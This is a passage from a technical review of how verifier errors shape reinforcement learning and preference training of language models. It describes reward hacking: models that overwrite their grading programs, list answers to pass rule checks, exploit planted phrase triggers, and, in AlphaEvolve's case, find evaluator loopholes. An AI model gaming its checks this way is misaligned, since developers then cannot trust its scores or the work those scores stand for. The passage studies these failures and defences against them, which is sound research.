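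Newer methods estimate how reliable each pair's label is. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) ignores a pair if the estimated chance that its label is reversed is one half, and trains on the opposite label if the chance is higher. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower when the policy strongly disagrees with the label. When they reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the errors increased. The model also beat DPO on the original labels, perhaps because those labels contained mistakes too.

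Such methods are limited in what they can find. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label has a 50% chance of being reversed, the best possible guess from that label alone is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true reward gap. That probability is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. A second label helps only if its errors are different, so rerunning a deterministic verifier doesn't help, because it returns the same verdict.

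The method also must assume that most labels are right. Flipping every label and every weight leaves its objective unchanged, so it starts from an ordinary DPO model to determine which version is correct. If the verifier has a consistent bias, that starting model will already have learned it, and the biased labels will look reliable.

### Why studies disagree about noise

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. In a chosen share of the answer groups, they inverted every test result, so passes became fails and fails became passes. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score was within one point of the clean run's 0.890, and with 30% it was about two points lower. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

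Inverting a whole group turns every advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average advantage is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the clean one, so it still has the correct sign when $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Errors that affect single answers are more disruptive because they scramble the order within the group. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were inverted, 0.864 when all the results of individual answers were inverted, and 0.854 when individual test results were inverted, compared with 0.900 for the clean run. These comparisons suggest that a verifier's error rate alone is a poor guide to the damage, though most had only two runs per setting.

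Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result by Lv and colleagues in mathematics. A Qwen model trained with rewards inverted on 40% of questions still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when rewards were inverted on only 30%.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different kind of error. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers that a Qwen mathematics model had produced. Average accuracy across their benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. The policy earned 149% more reward on the wrong key than on the right one because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

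Calculating J separately for each prompt reconciles the two sets of results. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. If the answer key lists that wrong answer as correct, the verifier rejects every correct output and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so its J on this prompt is −0.4. The verifier repeats this error on every pass through the data. Plesner and colleagues instead redrew the inversions at random each time a prompt came up, so J stayed positive on every prompt and the correct updates could outweigh the wrong ones over time.

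Most program errors are repeated rather than random, as Zhu and Kang point out in criticising the random-error studies. The tolerance results are less reassuring than they look because they apply to verifiers that err at random, which are rare in practice.

Knowing the error rate doesn't solve this problem. Zhu and Kang gave the true error rates to a method that corrects the policy's updates. With half the labels wrong, neither this method nor four other improved algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. Correcting the labels worked much better. When they repaired the faulty human-written answers in a sample of 600 database questions, models trained on the repaired set were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the original.

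But wrong labels that match the model's own errors don't always do so much damage. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels replaced, most models performed about as well as they did with correct labels. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% replaced, while Llama models got worse once 50% were replaced.

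Some of the disagreement is about what counts as tolerating wrong labels, since a model can improve a great deal over its starting point and still finish several points below a model trained on clean labels. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from what the models knew beforehand. On mathematics, Llama earned almost the same training reward whatever share of the labels was wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Qwen had seen far more mathematics and may have learned methods from the correct labels that carried over to new problems, while the wrong answers had little in common for it to learn. Rahman and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on examples of worked reasoning, after which it could improve with 70% of the labels wrong.

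Naturally occurring verifier errors often harm models less than these artificial ones. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing an answer checker's false negatives raised one model's final score from 51.82 to 54.46. In another study, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, which made the training reward an unreliable measure of progress.

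### Errors that reach the next model

Developers often train a new model on outputs from an older one, which is called distillation. They usually keep only the outputs that a verifier accepts, so the new model also learns from the verifier's false positives. With the verifier from the worked example, about 11% of the accepted outputs are bad if the older model succeeds 30% of the time, and about 73% are bad if it succeeds 2% of the time. Fixing the verifier afterwards doesn't remove what the new model has learned from the bad outputs.

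A small number of bad examples can lead a model to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the tests used to grade them, and 1.2% of the distilled examples contained cheating. Six models learned from these examples and then trained with RLVR. Two Qwen models began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Without the distilled examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real performance stopped improving rather than collapsing. Keeping only the examples that solved the task removed the inherited cheating, but this requires a better check than the one that was used to accept them.

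A model can also pass errors to itself. In majority-vote training, it answers a question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it, so the program correctly gives them no reward.

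That protection disappears as training makes the answers more alike. In another study in the survey, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers per question and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Moderately common answers were a major source of false rewards, because their frequency is a weak predictor of whether they are correct.

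A model can lose the ability to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which three models, after majority-vote training, lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve 0.7%, while the average success rate on a single attempt stayed level or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more consistent on problems it usually solves and stops solving those it solved only occasionally.

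An outside check on the majority answer can break the cycle, and the pipeline that translates answers into formal statements for Lean can provide one. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the real answer key.

### Improvement from random rewards

A model can improve after training even if its labels are unsound. Gupta and Joshi recount a 2025 experiment in which Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

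A random reward has a J of zero, so the improvement can't have come from information about which answers were correct. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which in their view strengthens tendencies the model already has. One of this model's tendencies was to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to help with mathematics.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.60% of the time, compared with 3.80% for a Llama model. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews these explanations and a third, that the gains come from details of the algorithm and the way researchers measured improvement. Gupta and Joshi report that in its experiments, clipping was too weak to explain the gains,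 and some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

Shao and colleagues had also trained a model on labels that were supposedly all wrong, and it finished within five points of one trained on clean labels. Part of the explanation is that Zhu and Kang found many right answers among those labels. Once they removed the right answers, the model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so it may have learned little more than the expected format from the wrong labels. Training with random numbers as the answer key left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy.

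*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model can already do. It applies them to versions of the open model OLMo 2 saved at successive points in its original training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and at a still later stage some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. This fits the view that the reward training brought out an ability the model already had.

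The cause is still in dispute, but developers can guard against the mistake anyway. Gupta and Joshi recommend training the same model with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected. Only improvement beyond those controls is then evidence for the verifier's labels. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score of Shao and colleagues' model only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

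## How models learn to satisfy the verifier without doing the task

A verifier error that the policy can learn to trigger is more dangerous than a random one, because the policy can then get the reward without doing the task. This is verifier gaming, which many papers call reward hacking. It requires no intent to cheat, because training makes any kind of output the verifier accepts more common, whether or not it does the task.

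A rare false positive on a hard prompt can matter more than a common one on an easy prompt. Suppose that on a hard prompt, one output in 10,000 is correct and one in 1,000 is a bad output that the verifier accepts. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of an accepted output and keeps the ratio of bad to correct ones the same. After 10 rounds, 48% of outputs are bad ones that pass, and after 20 rounds 91% are. On an easy prompt where 20% of outputs are correct at the start, bad outputs that begin at the same one in 1,000 level off at 0.5%, because correct outputs are far more numerous and multiply at the same rate. Gaming is therefore most likely where correct outputs are rare. The worst case is a broken task that no correct output can pass, because only false positives are rewarded.

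The calculation treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a shortcut it learns on hard prompts can spread to easy ones.

### Scoring a fixed set and scoring during training

A fixed set of DPO pairs contains only outputs that a model generated before the verifier scored them, so the verifier only has to be accurate on average over that set. Developers can estimate its accuracy by checking a random sample of the pairs, and the estimate still holds when training ends because the pairs don't change.

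Under RLVR, the verifier's scores change which outputs the model produces next, so the verifier's average accuracy at the start of training guarantees little. It has to be accurate on the outputs that training makes common, including those that were too rare at first for anyone to see. For example, a sample of 300 outputs has a 74% chance of missing a kind of output that occurs once in 1,000. With repeated rounds of DPO, in which each new policy generates the next set of outputs, the same problem develops more slowly, and developers can inspect each set before training on it.

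Training on a fixed set of preference pairs is safer, but it doesn't rule out gaming. Picking the best of many outputs is already a search. An output that occurs once in 1,000 samples on average will appear in 1.6% of groups of 16 and 63% of groups of 1,000. DSO's generator, for example, learned to add flat bases after training on a fixed set of pairs.

Wan and colleagues find three kinds of evidence for verifiers in robotics: agreement with human labels on a fixed set of runs, the performance of the policy that the verifier trains, and how well the verifier performs when a search looks for runs it scores wrongly. Agreement on a fixed set can be a misleading guide to how well a verifier works in training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which language-model graders were more accurate than rule-based checkers on a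 fixed dataset, but easier to game and worse for training.

A grader can also become less accurate simply because the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader without an answer key caught 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model and only 17% from a strong one. They suspect that tests on fixed outputs understate how often a policy in training finds exploitable errors, but note that nobody has measured this directly.

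### Planted false positives

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise exact verifier, which let them track true accuracy throughout training. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems and four answers per problem. The table shows accuracy on 500 other problems.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
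|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

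Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.4 points, while accepting any output that contained the word "python" destroyed its ability to do the task. The models began to write code they could not run and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to their normal working. In one example, the model answered −33.054 to a sum whose answer is 79.637. Rewarding the word "Certainly" also held accuracy down, even though the models only added it to the start of otherwise ordinary solutions, because once nearly every output earns the reward, the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

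To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of all outputs that contain it, calculated from true correctness instead of the faulty verifier's scores. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right overall, but only 5% of those containing a certain phrase are. Ignoring differences between prompts, the phrase has a conditional advantage of (0.05 − 0.20)/0.40, or about −0.4, where 0.40 is the standard deviation of correctness. They then trained OLMo many times, each time with a verifier that accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of the results show the pattern.

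| Accepted phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The model rewarded for using "reason step by", a phrase from its own instructions, ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model rewarded for it learned to solve the sums without using it. The phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working and then stalled progress. All the phrases compared appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs at the start, so the comparison doesn't show how a trigger that appears in one in 1,000 outputs would behave.

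A trigger also has to work reliably for a model to exploit it. When the verifier accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training went almost as well as with the exact verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on true correctness, not on how often the verifier errs. A simpler explanation is that right answers always earned the reward, so once a model could solve most of the sums, solving them earned more reward on average than using a trigger that worked half the time.

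Choosing a verifier by its error rate alone can lead to worse models. Egashira and colleagues changed a verifier that accepted near misses to accept them on only one side of the right answer. The changed verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but trained worse models, particularly in OLMo's case, probably because it pushed their estimates in one direction. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that methods for correcting verifier noise use error rates as input, but the effect of systematic errors depends on their pattern.

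The damage also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger had no effect. But its accuracy collapsed when the verifier accepted near misses, unless the tolerance was as tight as one part in 10,000. Developers therefore can't assume that a verifier that is safe with one model will be safe with another.

False negatives were much less harmful to accuracy, though they still changed behaviour. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. OLMo learned to add repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both runs would look successful if measured only by accuracy, but most English-speaking users would disagree.

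These are artificial errors on one arithmetic task, but the same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model, which suggests that it isn't limited to small models.

### Listing answers instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a shortcut that nobody had deliberately introduced. In their puzzles, a model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks the labels. A model can therefore pass by listing which trains are eastbound (train 0, train 3 and so on) without explaining why.

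The program does exactly what its developers wrote it to do, so it would pass verification and fail validation.

To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues consistently rename every train and car but leave colours and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names fails because those names no longer exist. An answer is a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

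Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, both trained with RLVR, produced such shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as models without RLVR, produced none. There were 40 shortcuts in the easier ten puzzle levels and 458 in the harder ten. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Gupta and Joshi report that one model took the shortcut on up to 74% of hard tasks. This fits the earlier calculation, in which gaming takes over where correct answers are rare.

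These model families differ in many ways besides RLVR, so comparing them can't establish the cause. In a more convincing controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model with the same procedure and changed only the verifier. When the usual check provided the reward, a gap between scores on the original and renamed puzzles appeared midway through training, after about 250 steps, and kept growing. When the renamed check provided the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

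Some answers looked like rules but named particular cars, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". Helff and colleagues suggest this may be a sign that training encourages models to hide the shortcut. The evidence for that is weak, because the usual check gives a plain list and a disguised one the same reward. A model asked for a rule may simply phrase its list as one.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

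The best evidence on the other side comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which relied on the real faults in a widely used test suite. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task.

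The weak tests inflated the training reward, but the copy trained on them finished only 0.20 points behind the copy trained on larger test suites when both were scored on held-out tasks. The upper limit of the estimated gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. The small gap is more persuasive because Zhang scored the held-out tasks with the larger kind of suite, which should have favoured the copy trained on it.

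About half of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test suite were wrong, so the weak tests did reward bad code. But the share of these wrong programs was already at its long-run level in the first training steps and didn't grow, even when training ran for twice as many steps. The untrained model had already been writing the same wrong programs. Two other small models gave similar results.

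This is compatible with the planted-trigger results of Egashira and colleagues, where one word earned the reward on every problem, so every training step could reinforce the same habit. A program that wrongly passes the three tests for one task usually earns nothing on the next. Developers can judge how dangerous a false positive is by asking whether a single habit would trigger it on many prompts, as Helff's lists do.

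Zhang's result may not extend to larger models or longer training, and Zhang doesn't claim that it does. A more capable model might find one general way to pass test suites that check too little, instead of exploiting each suite's weaknesses separately.

### Simulators and numerical checks

Optimisation found weaknesses in simulators long before anyone used them to train language models. In the early 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims bred virtual creatures by keeping those that swam or walked best in a simulated world. He warned that evolution would exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, even rounding error.

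A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a simulator moves a springy limb forward by a time step $h$, using the limb's old position and speed to calculate both new ones. If $\omega$ measures how fast the limb vibrates, each step multiplies its energy by

$$1 + \omega^2 h^2$$

With $\omega h = 0.01$, the energy grows by 1% in 100 steps, which an engineer might accept. With $\omega h = 0.1$, it grows 2.7-fold. A creature that twitches ten times as fast therefore gains much more energy from the simulation error, and selection for speed favours twitching. An error estimate based on ordinary movement would have been correct for that movement but would not have revealed the problem. Many current physics engines avoid this steady gain by calculating the new speed first and using it to update the position, but they still make approximations elsewhere, especially when objects touch.

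Mathematical searches have the same problem. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. A language model writes programs that search for a mathematical object, an evaluator scores what they find, and the model modifies some of the better programs. The model's weights never change, but the search still optimises for the score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions.

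One loophole arises when a condition should hold everywhere but the verifier tests it only at certain points. For example, a verifier that checks whether a function is positive by testing it only at multiples of 0.1 would accept $\cos(20\pi x)$, which equals 1 at each of those points but −1 halfway between them.

Georgiev and colleagues describe several evaluators that they designed to resist this sort of thing:

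| Problem | Weakness of a simple check | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange infinitely long cylinders so that each touches all the others | Nearly parallel cylinders can exploit numerical inaccuracy | Require the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube |
| Find a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distance | Moving points very close together or far apart can make distances look equal | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
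| Find a function whose last change of sign comes early | Rounded decimal arithmetic can misplace the sign change | Use exact fractions, which is slower |
| Find the largest 3D "sofa" that can pass through a corridor with two turns | Errors build up over thousands of calculated intersections | Move a cloud of points in tiny steps and count only volume that provably stays inside |

The stricter check gave the new sofa a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84. The best earlier candidate had an estimated volume of about 1.77, so the new sofa is larger even by the guaranteed figure.

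A fast, loose check can be good enough for mathematicians, because they need only one good construction and can test the best candidate with a slow, exact check. A final test can't do the same for a training run, because the loose check has already shaped the policy by then.

An evaluator can be numerically exact and still test too narrow a set of cases. For a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would work on grids of any size, but scored it only on sizes that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those sizes, but its program gave inconsistent results for others.

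In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to question three guards, played by a cheap language model, to find a prize of $110. It soon found a logically perfect strategy, which earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the questions. It then tried clearer wording and eventually reached the full $110 with questions that told the guards to abandon their roles. The highest-scoring program was therefore a worse solution to the puzzle than an earlier one.

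### What the theory rules out

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) builds on a definition from Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Suppose one policy gives correct answers 60% of the time and otherwise fails the check. A second gives correct answers 50% of the time and incorrect answers that pass 30% of the time. The verifier scores the second policy higher, 0.8 to 0.6, although it gives fewer correct answers.

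If a policy can produce any mixture of outputs, one false positive is enough to let the verifier's score rise while the true reward falls. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that when every possible policy counts, a proxy is safe from this only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Almost no verifier meets that standard, but it is stricter than developers need because training reaches only some policies. For a finite list of policies, safe proxies that differ from the true reward do exist. Using a verifier to choose among five finished models is therefore much less risky than using it to train one.

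Moya and colleagues ask when training will actually make the model worse. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are bad. If the verifier rejects no correct output, the share of correct outputs is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%, correct outputs fall from 45% to 42%, although the reward has gone up by 10 points. In general, correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

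$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as bad outputs make up a larger share of the outputs that pass, and the right side is the correctness gained as more outputs pass.

Two effects drive $q$. First, bad outputs that pass contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The second effect depends on what the outputs have in common. If correct programs tend to be tidier than rejected ones, and the bad programs that pass are tidier still, training towards correct programs also favours the bad ones that pass. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and limit gaming.

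The training log alone provably can't show whether a model did the task or only satisfied the verifier. If a program passes every test, the log records "pass" whether or not the program fails on some untested input, so no analysis of the log can separate the two cases, however complete the log is. For the same reason, no method that uses only the log can guarantee to reduce bad outputs without also reducing correct ones, and neither can a KL penalty.

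The proof assumes that the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. A different test suite or a person who reads the outputs adds another source. Moya and colleagues use labels from audits of some accepted outputs to correct each update. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend.

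### Defences

Developers should keep the grading program where the model being trained can't alter it. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a small model that could overwrite its grading program eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

Developers can also look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. The counts predicted where training would later reward false positives (rank correlation 0.80). This audit can find only mistakes that the untrained model already makes and the larger suite catches, so it would miss a shortcut that emerges only during training.

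Renaming the objects in a problem is an effective defence against shortcuts that depend on their names. Helff and colleagues' check, which renames the trains, removed the incentive to list them by name. It would still accept a list that described each eastbound train by its full set of colours and other properties, because renaming doesn't change those. Testing the rule on new trains, or limiting its length, would catch many such lists. Rewording can also expose gaming of learned graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rephrasing a policy's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a grader of reasoning steps.

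Egashira and colleagues tested using an exact verifier on only some steps. When the planted error had caused a plateau, using the exact verifier on every tenth step mostly fixed the problem. When the error had caused a collapse, as "python" did, every tenth step only slowed the decline, and preventing it took the exact verifier on every second step. In a run of 500 steps with 256 outputs each, the exact verifier would check 12,800 outputs if used every tenth step and 64,000 if used every second step.

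In most cases the models kept using the trigger but also learned to solve the problem. Once every output contained the trigger, the faulty verifier gave them all the same reward, so only the trusted steps still changed the model's behavior. The method can therefore restore accuracy without removing the trigger from the model's outputs.

The trigger that worked half the time suggests that making shortcuts unreliable could be an easier defence. Developers could draw a different set of hidden tests each time a task comes up, so that code written for one set would often fail the next. Egashira and colleagues didn't try this, and it wouldn't fix a weakness that all the sets share.

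A verifier held out of training can reveal gaming that the training score misses. Zhang's larger test suite exposed it in the copy trained on weak tests, and Li and colleagues' shape measurements exposed it in the objects with flat bases. The held-out check should measure something different from the training check, since a second program that misses the same errors will accept the same wrong outputs.

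A held-out verifier becomes less useful the more developers use it to decide which training runs to keep, because they can end up fitting their models to it. The modellers described by Oreskes and colleagues did this with their test data. Suppose ten runs have all learned to game the training verifier, and the held-out verifier has a 10% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will pass.

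## Qualities the verifier does not score

Training can lose qualities people value even when the verifier applies its rule correctly to every output and no policy games it. Suppose two programs pass every test, but only one has clear names and documentation. The test suite scores them equally and a script drops the pair as a tie, so the policy gets no training signal about clarity.

When the verifier does not score clarity, training can make outputs less clear in two ways. Clarity may drift if it has no effect on the score, because nothing in training keeps it stable. If less clear outputs score higher, training pushes the policy toward them. Drift is usually easy to correct, but restoring clarity in the second case lowers the score somewhat.

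### When an unscored quality drifts

The RLVR objective with a KL penalty, as in the *Tulu 3* recipe, predicts what should happen to a quality that the verifier ignores. The policy that maximises it exactly is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{v(x,y)/\beta}$$

Every passing output has the same $v$, so training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose half of the reference model's programs pass, and 60% of the passing programs and 40% of the failing ones have documentation. Before training, 50% of all programs have documentation. Once nearly all programs pass, about 60% have it, although nothing rewarded it. If documentation had been more common in the failing programs, training would have made it less common overall.

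Real training only approximates this solution. It samples a few answers per prompt, and each update changes weights that the model uses for every other prompt, so even a quality unrelated to passing the verifier can drift. The chemistry model ether0 lost most of its ability to hold a conversation because none of its checks rewarded that ability.

Developers can test for a trade-off by also rewarding the quality the verifier does not score and tracking the verifier's score. If that score falls, lowering the quality had probably helped raise it, but if the score holds, the quality was probably drifting without affecting it.

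### What happens when the omitted quality competes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an AI system whose score covers only some of the attributes of the world that people value. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually requires less of another. They prove that this trade-off can leave people arbitrarily worse off.

Take two attributes of a program, speed $x$ and readability $y$, with a shared budget of $x + y \le 6$. Zero is barely acceptable and negative values are worse. People value the program at

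$$U = 2 - 2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$$

so each extra unit of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The score counts only speed.

| Stage | Speed (the score) | Readability | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| Spare budget used up | 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Trade-off begins | 5 | 1 | 1.47 |
| | 6 | 0 | 0.98 |
| | 8 | −2 | −2.00 |
| | 10 | −4 | −14.00 |

At first the program gets faster without becoming less readable, and people are better off. Once the budget runs out, each gain in speed makes the program less readable, and the value falls while the score keeps rising. A developer who stopped at the second row would think the score was a good one.

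The first theorem is that if the optimisation settles, every unscored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if an unscored attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on a scored attribute and get a higher score. The second theorem is that total value eventually falls below any chosen level if an unscored attribute can fall far enough.

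The second theorem requires that the states that are both achievable and worth at least a given amount form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns and a fixed budget ensure this in the example. The outcome depends just as much on how low readability can fall. If it can't fall below 2, the program ends with a speed of 4 and a value of 1.69, which is higher than the value it started with.

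Two other assumptions fit RLVR less well. The score must always reward more of what it measures, and the system must keep optimising the same score to the end. A pass/fail verifier that accepts any speed of 3 or more gives full reward in the second row, so going further earns nothing more. Training also stops after a fixed number of steps and often includes a KL penalty. The model also requires the attributes to compete, which is an open question for many real qualities, since clear code, for example, may well be easier to get right.

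Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. If the system can hold every unscored attribute constant, a suitable score rises only when total value rises, but this requires protecting attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep changing the score to cover whatever matters most at the time. At a speed of 5 and a readability of 1, a small gain in readability is worth 16 times as much as an equal gain in speed, so they would switch the score to readability. This works only if people see the change before the system has moved too far. The guarantee also assumes that the system never lowers an unscored attribute without raising the score, so it does not cover drift.

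### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

The best measurements of what tests leave out come from software. Contributors to an open-source project submit changes as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. The maintainers consider both whether the code works and whether they will be able to maintain it for years.

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for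 any rejection.

METR also slipped in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

After that adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Both rates cover all 95 tasks, and a patch that failed the tests counts as rejected. METR's unadjusted counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks on average, and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 21%, or about three in eight of the patches that passed.

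METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With 47 patches, sampling error alone means the true acceptance rate could be roughly 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap could therefore be about 18 to 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. The first two are ordinary false positives, which better tests could catch. Only the third concerns a quality the tests weren't meant to score, so the loss from unscored qualities is smaller than 24 points.

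The reasons for rejecting patches also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had similar merge rates, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Unscored quality can therefore improve from one model to the next, and it can differ between models with similar test scores.

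METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. The models had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study used one way of running the models on part of one benchmark, and the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some old human patches. METR also made choices that favoured the models, deleting stray debugging files and asking the maintainers not to require new tests. The gap seemed to widen over time, but METR calls the evidence for this weak, and the trend nearly disappears if only the leading model at each date is counted.

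The study also compares finished models, so it can't show that training on tests made their code worse. An earlier METR study suggests that the tests neither reward nor penalize qualities such as formatting. For *Research Update*, published in August 2025, METR staff reviewed 15 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at real programming tasks. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, but none was ready to merge. Formatting problems affected 75% of the attempts that passed and 73% of those that failed, while documentation problems affected 75% and 89%, respectively. The sample is tiny, but if passing is so weakly related to formatting, rewarding passes should do little to improve it.

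### The people on the other side of the comparison

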